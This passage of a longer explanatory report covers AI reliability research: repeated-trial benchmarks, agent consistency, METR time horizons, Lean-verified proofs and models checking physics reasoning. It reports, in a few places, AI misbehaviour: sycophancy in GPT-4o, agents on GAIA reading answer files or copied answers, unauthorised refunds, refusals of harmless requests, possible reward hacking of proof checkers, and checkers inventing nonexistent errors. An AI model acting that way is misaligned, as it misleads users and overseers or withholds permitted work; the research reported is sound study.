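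Developers' choices also affect how sycophantic a model is. Gubailovsky recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it praised even harmful ideas. OpenAI said it had relied too heavily on users' immediate ratings in training. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) later found ChatGPT-5 less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o in the ordinary chat interface, though it still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour. The study also tested one model twice through its developer interface, two months apart, and got opposite results.

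It is too early to know whether the forecasting failure will fade. Merrill and colleagues published their result in May 2026, and the strongest model they tested scores below GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. One reason to expect this failure to last longer than miscounted letters is that the forecasting benchmarks they reviewed all use yes-or-no or threshold scores. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would see forecasts improving and have no reason to correct the upper tail.

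## Do more capable models succeed every time?

More capable models succeed more often at any given task, but succeeding every time is much harder. Even the best models of late 2026 sometimes fail on questions that most people can answer in about a minute.

### Easy questions asked again and again

Zhou and colleagues found that models released up to 2023 were rarely fully reliable even on the easiest questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google tested whether this still holds. They wrote 544 short prompts that need no expertise. One includes a picture of coffee mugs, and the model has to count those in front with no steam rising from them. Others require it to reverse a string, follow a formatting rule or keep track of an object as it moves.

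The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants, which change the names, the order of the clauses or the layout but keep the logic. The team ran every prompt six times on each of 18 models, without tools. From these runs they estimated pass^4, the chance that four attempts at a prompt all succeed. If $c$ of the six runs were right, the chance that four runs picked from the six were all right is

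$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}4=\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

Each prompt's score is 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five and 1/15 for four. The family score is the product of the four promp

scores, which is the chance of 16 successes in a row. One wrong answer in a family's 24 runs cuts the family score from 1 to 1/3.

The table shows ten of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested. All figures are percentages.

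| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries across a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 67.6 |
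| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 63.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 89.4 | 76.3 | 41.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 85.4 | 60.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 18.6 |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when all 16 tries must succeed. Most of the increase comes from compounding the single-try difference over 16 tries. If every try were independent, Astra would succeed on all 16 0.978¹⁶ = 70% of the time and Opus 0.912¹⁶ = 23%, a gap of 47 points. Both models do much better than that because their failures cluster on particular prompts. Treating only the four prompts as independent gives 0.975⁴ = 90% for Astra and 0.878⁴ = 59% for Opus, close to the measured scores. The ratio of their failure rates changes little, with Opus failing four times as often as Astra on a single try and about five times as often when all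 16 must succeed.

The second and third columns of figures also distinguish prompts that a model gets wrong every time from those it gets right only sometimes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite solves 83.6% of prompts at least once in four tries but only 52.6% all four times, so its result on nearly a third of the prompts varies between runs, and trying again would help. For GPT-6.2 Astra the difference is 0.4 points. Nearly all its remaining failures are on prompts that it gets wrong every time, so trying again would hardly ever help.

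Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail for lack of ability, because nearly every model solves almost every family at least once. That test is lenient, since one right answer to any of a family's four prompts counts as solving the family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from prompts that a model failed all six times.

### Model tier, reasoning effort and images

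Each company's larger and more expensive models generally did better than its small, fast ones. But Gemini 4 Neon, Google's middle tier, scored 5 points higher on whole families than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, though the margin of error on each score is about 6 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.6 points lower than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, and it lost 4.4 points by refusing 1.6% of these harmless requests. Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the factual test described earlier, ranked only ninth here.

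The family score rose quickly between versions, from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Fable 5.2, and from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Reasoning effort made a large difference to some models and none to others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on whole families at low effort and 67.6% at its maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 74.3% to 92.4%, though its written reasoning grew from an average of 14 tokens to only 204. Gemini 4 Neon wrote more than twelve times as much at its highest setting as at its lowest and did no better. A little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort.

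Extra reasoning helped far more with symbols than with images. Going from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following families, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision families. A model that misreads an image can reason correctly from the wrong facts and still get the wrong answer. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow points, made up 73% of all wrong answers. The nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only families and between 64% and 89% on those with images.

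People who tried the original prompts did best on vision tasks and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, the reverse of the models' order. Users will therefore often misjudge which tasks they can trust a model with if they go by how easy the tasks feel.

### Prompts that earlier models had failed

The exam does not show how often models fail at ordinary easy requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that models had already got wrong. Five models from the first half of 2026 tried each original prompt four times, and the team kept it only if at least one attempt was wrong. The variants had to pass a similar filter with seven models. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team had finished collecting prompts, so the filter did not select against them directly, though they may share weaknesses with their predecessors. The seven models used to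 filter the variants were three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the prompts may be harder for Google's and Anthropic's models.

The exam also doesn't show that people are more reliable. Four people attempted each original prompt, and the team kept only the prompts that at least three of them solved. On those prompts, each person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the twelve best models on a single try. The team didn't ask people to answer all four prompts of a family four times each.

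### Why identical requests give different results

Developers can usually turn off a model's random choice of words by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable next word. Even then, the same request often gives different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. On a standard computer, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the size of each batch can change the order in which the chips add. If two words are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

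One changed word can lead an agent to a different search, web page and result. Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation with the temperature set to zero wherever possible. Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so they left those models at the companies' defaults, and the results for those models may also include ordinary random choice.

### Four dimensions of agent reliability

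The Princeton team borrowed its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures have serious consequences. It divides reliability into four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does.

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds. Others had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

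Each agent attempted every task five times. The team then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed details such as field names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence, and a language model checked for violations such as a wrong charge or a change the customer had not authorised.

Outcome consistency measures whether the five attempts at a task agree. If $p$ is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is

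$$(2p-1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail. Four successes score (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all tasks.

The first version of the study used a faulty formula, which several readers spotted. The formula divided an estimate of the variance by $p(1-p)$ and subtracted the result from 1. With five runs, that estimate is always 5/4 of $p(1-p)$, so whenever the runs disagreed, the formula gave 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the researchers' program changed to zero. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs therefore scored zero, the same as one that succeeded in three.

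The *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also describes three problems that could help agents find GAIA's answers during the original tests. Each task's folder contained a file with the correct answer, which the agent could open. The paths of attached files included the benchmark's name, a clue that the task was a test. And many agents went straight to websites that had copied the answers. The team removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common copies. They also fixed faults that had hindered agents, including a missing component that made them fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. The final version's GAIA results are therefore more accurate than the preprint's, which could credit an agent for finding the answer instead of working it out.

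### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

In the final results, accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

The dimensions moved differently. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Agents coped well with broken tools and altered data formats, but many still stumbled when someone reworded the instructions. Newer models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The tracker's pages *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how this looks for two releases from one company:

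| τ-bench result | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 60.3 | 79.5 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| ECE | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording (%) | 87 | 100 |

Every measure improved, but consistency improved the least. With only 26 tasks, each task accounts for nearly 4 percentage points of accuracy, so small differences mean little. Results also depend heavily on the kind of work. According to *Agent: GPT-5.5*, the model's overall consistency was 0.84 on τ-bench but 0.61 on GAIA. This score also covers the steps the model takes and the resources it uses.

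The overall score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, makes the lag hard to interpret. Robustness was already between 0.84 and 0.99 for all 15 agents, so a third of the score had little room to rise, which understates progress in reliability. Predictability overstates progress because it is one minus the Brier score, which improves with accuracy even when a model gets no better at judging its own work.

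### Why small models can look consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. The action records partly support this, since agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order.

The formula suggests another reason. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. If a better model turns five failures into four successes and a failure, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.36, though any user would prefer it. Consistency should therefore be lowest for agents that succeed about half the time, and the tracker's leaderboard, which averages the two benchmarks, broadly fits this:

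| Agents | Accuracy (%) | Average outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Four most accurate | 75–80 | 0.84 |
| Next ten | 28–71 | 0.68 |
| Least accurate | 17 | 0.80 |

This also helps explain why the Google exam gave such a different impression. Its questions are easy enough that strong models nearly always succeed, while weak ones succeed on some runs and fail on others. On hard tasks, weak models nearly always fail and strong ones are inconsistent. For a user who needs success every time, pass^k is the right measure because it gives no credit for consistent failure.

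### How long a task can be

Longer tasks offer more chances to go wrong. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to a model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the length at which the curve predicts the model would succeed half the time is called its 50% time horizon. In March 2025, the longest horizon of any model was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of mostly software tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

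Half the time is not good enough for most work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out the horizon for other success rates. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, like a radioactive atom that may decay at any moment. Then its 50% horizon $h$ is a half-life, and its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

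$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The longest task that the agent completes with probability $p$ is

$$t_p = h\,\log_2(1/p)$$

For a horizon of 27 hours, this gives a task length of 27 × 0.322 = 8.7 hours at 80% reliability and 27 × 0.0145 = 0.39 hours, or about 23 minutes, at 99%. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate divides the task length by roughly ten, so at 99.9% it is only about two minutes.

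Ord suggests that long tasks have many parts, that failing any one part means failing the whole task, and that agents rarely recover from earlier mistakes. If so, an agent with a 50% chance of completing each day's work would have only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord offered this model as a rough fit to METR's early data on 170 tasks and did not claim that it would hold for other tasks.

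### Measured horizons at 80%

METR's 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025) repeats METR's published figures for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 date from February 2026.

The last two columns show what each model's ratio would imply for an agent with a 27-hour horizon. They use the kind of curve METR fits, $S(t)=1/(1+(t/h)^\beta)$, in which a smaller $\beta$ means success declines more gradually as tasks get longer. The success rate is 80% where $(t/h)^\beta$ = 1/4 and 99% where $(t/h)^\beta$ = 1/99, so the measured ratio determines $\beta$ and the rest of the curve.

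| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon if 50% is 27 hours | 99% horizon if 50% is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | – | – | 0.32 | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 | 6.9 hours | 17 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 | 2.0 hours | 16 seconds |

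The 80% horizon grew about fourfold from the first of these models to the last, while the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold. But estimates of long horizons are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because the test had few very long tasks and the model had solved nearly all of its tasks.

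The 99% figures are even less reliable, because they come from extending a curve far beyond the range where it fits best. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A curve fitted on the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with task length could easily be wrong about tasks of a few minutes.

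The estimated growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

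### A failure rate for tasks or for attempts

METR's curve averages over tasks, so an 80% horizon of one hour does not show whether an agent fails each hour-long task a fifth of the time or always fails the same fifth of them.

The same averaging complicates Ord's model. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, recounts that Ord gave up the idea of a constant failure rate after another researcher fitted curves in which the rate seemed to fall as a task went on. Zhao shows that such curves can arise even if the rate is constant on each task. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on each task, with a half-life of 10 hours on half of the tasks and 1 hour on the rest. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks and 29% of eight-hour ones. A single constant rate that matched the first figure would predict only 7% for the second. The agent does better than that because nearly all its successes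 on eight-hour tasks come from the easier half, even though its failure rate never falls during a task.

Repeated runs give a better view, and they show that much of what looks like unreliability on METR's tasks is consistent failure on particular ones, as it is for the best models on the Google exam. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Another analysis found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if all tasks of a given length were equally hard, runs were independent and Ord's model held. If the measured ratio held for a 27-hour horizon, the agent would have an even chance of four successes in a row on tasks of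 11 or 12 hours, instead of less than 7.

Reading the curve as a failure rate over time assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work done by itself. Zhao also tested this assumption, in four experiments on two open reasoning models. Asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps that the short and long versions shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the effect. The tasks were artificial, but the results suggest that a 16-hour job may be harder than two 8-hour jobs in a row.

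### The same task or a harder one

Ord's approximate model shows how AI agents can become more reliable while their users see the same share of tasks fail. An agent with a one-hour horizon completes half of all one-hour tasks. With a 27-hour horizon it completes 2^(−1/27) = 97.5% of them, so failures fall from one in two to about one in 40. But if users move on to 27-hour tasks, half will still fail, and each failure will waste much more work.

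A high success rate on individual tasks also doesn't mean a model will reliably complete a long chain of them. If a model has a 97.5% chance of completing each of 100 independent one-hour tasks, it has about an 8% chance of completing them all.

Near-perfect reliability arrives late for the same reason. Under Ord's model, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given task length 6.1 doublings later. That takes 22 months at METR's current doubling rate, or about 29 months with the flatter curve implied by the GPT-5 figures. If the trend continues, models might succeed 99% of the time in about two years on a task they can first do half the time today. At any given time, models are still unreliable on the tasks they have only just become able to do.

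AI performance on work inside companies may lag further. METR's early tasks could all be scored automatically and involved no interaction with other agents, which isn't true of much real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because the comparison combines different tasks and methods, and Naam had to infer the METR-style horizons from general capability scores. Still, differences in method alone probably don't explain a gap this large.

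How much an agent's remaining failures matter depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Programmers adopted AI coding tools with this kind of review long before the tools were dependable. The same agent would be unacceptable running a refund desk by itself, because its mistakes would take effect without review.

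## Are the answers of more capable models easier to check?

More capable models have made it much easier to check an agent's mathematical proofs, because a computer program can do it. Most other work has no such checker, so the people and models that review it often rely on clues that can lead them to miss mistakes, such as whether the final answer looks right.

### How a proof checker works

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Its creator, Leo de Moura, gives a small example in the slides *Lean*. He defines a number $n$ as odd if $n = 2k + 1$ for some $k$. To prove that 3 is odd, the writer supplies $k = 1$, and Lean confirms that 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. If the writer supplies $k = 2$, the result is 5 and Lean rejects the proof.

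Longer proofs consist of many such steps. The author can find the steps by any method, including automated search. Nobody has to trust the method, because a small program called the kernel checks the finished proof.

An ordinary proof leaves out obvious steps and builds on earlier papers, so readers depend on the care of its author and referees. Anthropic gives the example of Andrew Wiles, who presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Several mathematicians had been checking it intensively for two months when a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. A reader of a Lean proof instead needs to trust the checking software and confirm that the theorem means what its author claims. Because the author's reputation no longer matters, the method is well suited to AI models that sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.

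### Two very large proofs

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London launched a community project to put the proof into Lean, a task mathematicians expected to take years. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete version written by dozens of Claude agents in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic states that humans wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they sometimes suggested priorities. The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the project, but they succeeded once they worked from a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

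A month later, the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean, nearly 2,900 for each original page.

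The work also exposed many problems that human checking had missed. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 were departures from the published record that Axiom considered noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key part of the classification. The published proof was wrong but the theorem is true, according to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026). *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, proves the theorem in a different way. In November, Axiom released a Lean version of a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry (*The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, 2026).

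In these cases, greater capability made mathematics easier to verify. Lean could already check proofs reliably, but translating a proof into Lean took people so long that they rarely did it for large results. AI agents now do most of that work.

### What people still have to check

The kernel can verify that a proof proves its formal statement, but not that the statement means what the author intended. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake is harmless in practice, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the proof may pass. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that an author can give the name "TheRiemannHypothesis"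 to a statement that isn't the Riemann hypothesis, or redefine the natural numbers so that a different claim looks like Fermat's.

The statement of Anthropic's proof is easy to check because it is one line long and a program confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which the library's maintainers have checked. The statement of the classification is harder to check because it names 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and by mid-November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the exceptional groups.

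Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If an error in a definition had left a real group off the list, the claim that the list is complete would be false, and no proof could succeed. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to admit extra groups, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. Someone has to read the definitions to check for that error.

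Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 results with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. A reader who saw the paper and code together could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole result.

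Someone also has to run the check, which can take a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's proof, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The reader should then have Lean list the assumptions the proof uses, because authors can add assumptions or use the command "sorry" to skip a step, and the list shows both.

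The checking software can also have faults. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates this with a joke proof in Lean. Lean can evaluate an expression either by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. The company found a text operation for which the first method returned an empty string and the second returned the full text. Combining the results "proved" that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and Lean can derive anything from a contradiction. The fault was not in the kernel, and the proof's list of assumptions showed an extra one, that the compiler is correct. Lean's developers fixed the problem within five days. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions, so this trick doesn't affect it. But Buzzard's post also mentions a soundness bug in Lean, the kind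 that can let a false proof through. Trail of Bits recommends using independently written kernels, since two of them are unlikely to share a bug.

The company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. A model could use the same ability to cheat. If a developer rewards it for getting proofs past Lean, exploiting a bug may be easier than proving the theorem. Checkers therefore need to improve along with the models that use them. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven mathematicians and computer scientists raise a broader concern about haste (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026). They welcome a coordinated effort to formalize mathematics but warn that a poor one would probably do lasting damage.

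### Programs that pass their tests

Software has the same gap between what a computer checks and what people want. Suppose a restaurant orders a program that splits bills equally, and tests it on £30 among three people and £80 among four. A program that rounds each share down to the nearest penny passes both tests. But when three people split a £100 bill, it charges them £33.33 each, and the restaurant loses a penny.

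Even a formal proof can only show that a program meets the requirements someone wrote down. For example, a programmer might prove that a sorting program always returns its list in order, but a program that always returns an empty list also meets that requirement. The programmer must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. A good programmer would understand this without being told, and a capable model often will too, but a passed test or a valid proof can't show that it did if nobody wrote the requirement down.

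### Correctness without understanding

A checked proof also doesn't show that anyone understands it, and this was true before AI models wrote proofs. According to slides from Lean (2026), the Fields medallist Peter Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin, using Lean as a guide, verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

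AI has made such cases common enough that the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its policies. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry that such authors could not answer basic questions about their own results.

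For its 2027 meeting, STOC limits each author to five submissions, names the authors and makes every paper public. Authors must also send a video explaining the work, which should be 20 to 30 minutes long according to the call for papers. The committee still judges the paper, but members can use the video when they suspect the authors don't understand what they submitted. Authors and reviewers may use language models if they disclose it.

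The rules are also a response to the number of submissions. STOC received about 800 papers in each of the two previous years, and its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, or many more without new limits. The public list has 1,665 papers. The committee has 99 members, so each member would have about 17 papers to read even if every paper had only one reader. The field can fall behind on checking even as individual results become easier to check, because models produce results faster than people can read them.

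### Checking reasoning with and without the answer

Most scientific arguments are not written in Lean, so people and, increasingly, other AI models have to check them. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well models check reasoning, and whether giving them the correct answer helps them find faults in the reasoning or only notice wrong answers.

They selected 79 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* that require several steps of reasoning. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. The team recorded whether each final answer was right and which step, if any, contained the first false claim. Physicists reviewed 174 of the solutions, two AI models debated all of them, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.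 Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had wrong answers, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step.

Eight models then checked the solutions, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written a third of them. In one condition they saw only the question and the solution. In another they also saw the correct answer and a warning that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions a checker flags and the share of sound ones it passes. A checker that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5.

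| Average over the eight checkers | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Faulty solutions flagged | 0.619 | 0.836 |
| Sound solutions passed | 0.655 | 0.757 |
| First false step identified exactly | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Checkers caught more faulty solutions when they had the answer, but nearly all the improvement came from solutions with wrong answers, where the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points. Among the 24 solutions with right answers but false steps, the share flagged fell by 8 points (95% confidence interval from a fall of 20 to a rise of 3). The study therefore found no evidence that having the answer helps a checker catch faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer.

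The overall score can be misleading because a program can score well without reading the reasoning. A program that flags a solution only when the final answer is wrong catches 83 of the 107 faulty solutions (0.776) and raises no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1)/2 = 0.888, higher than the average checker achieved with the same answer, although it can't identify any false steps.

Such a program would miss the error in one solution, to a question about what happens to part of a violin model when a player fits a mute. The answer had to include whether a particular quantity goes up or down. That quantity was a resonance frequency, but the AI model argued that an amplitude decreases instead. The added mass also lowers the frequency, so "down" was correct by luck. Only one other solution reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. In the remaining 22, the AI model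 corrected the error, or the error concerned a side point or didn't affect the result, so missing it would often do little harm.

### Swapping the answer

Solutions with right and wrong answers differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a more direct test with seven of the checkers. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the checkers that each answer was correct, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The share of solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when the checkers had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer.

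The false answer even made checkers overlook errors they could find without it. In 177 cases, a checker with no answer had identified the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The same checkers passed 98 of these faulty solutions when they had the matching false answer, but only two when they had the true answer.

In the reverse test, the researchers gave the checker 50 sound solutions and a wrong answer presented as correct. The share of solutions it flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new cases, the checker reported a nonexistent error in a step of the argument instead of saying that the conclusion disagreed with the supplied answer. Anyone who read those reports without checking the physics would think it had found a specific mistake.

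A checker can reasonably rely on a trusted answer, since a solution that agrees with one is more likely to be right, but the trusted answer has to be correct. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically defective. The study used corrected answers, but the original ones would mislead a checker on about one question in six. A model that reproduced a faulty official answer would then pass for the same reason as in the first swapped-answer test.

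### Do stronger models make better checkers?

Stronger models were much better checkers when they weren't given the answer. The table lists all eight checkers. AUROC measures how well a checker's confidence separates faulty solutions from sound ones. The last column shows the change in the share of wrong-answer solutions that the checker flagged when it received the matching false answer instead of no answer.

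| Checker | Balanced accuracy without the answer | AUROC | Effect of a matching false answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | 0.473 | −18.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.528 | 0.514 | −23.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.540 | 0.536 | −24.4 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.595 | 0.570 | −58.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | 0.642 | −26.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.644 | 0.702 | not tested |
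| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | 0.816 | −57.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.844 | 0.901 | −64.1 |

The three weakest checkers were barely better than guessing. Claude Fable 5 caught 73% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged only 4% of the sound ones. Capability helps a great deal when a model has to judge the reasoning itself. Giving the checkers the true answer hid this difference. The smaller Qwen model then caught 96% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable caught 99%, because both could compare each solution's final answer with the true one.

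Strong models also missed more errors when given a false answer. The share of wrong-answer solutions that Fable flagged fell from 83% to 19%, and Gemini's fell from 84% to 27%. Both then caught fewer errors than any of the other five checkers had caught when given no answer. Their falls were large partly because they started with higher rates, whereas Qwen2.5 had flagged only 37% to begin with.

The order in which checkers see the solution and the true answer may also matter. When they gave a verdict before seeing the true answer and could then revise it, they identified the first false step in 42% of faulty solutions, the best result in any condition.

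The strongest evidence comes from the swapped-answer tests, which kept each solution fixed. The finding about right answers with faulty reasoning rests on only 24 solutions, and the labels are uncertain. In a pilot, human annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step where it occurred. The study tested whether the written argument was sound, not whether it reflected how the model reached its answer.

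### People and models as reviewers

Much paid work has no official answer, so someone has to judge its quality. Epoch AI judged how well models did tasks from its own staff, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first round in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees.

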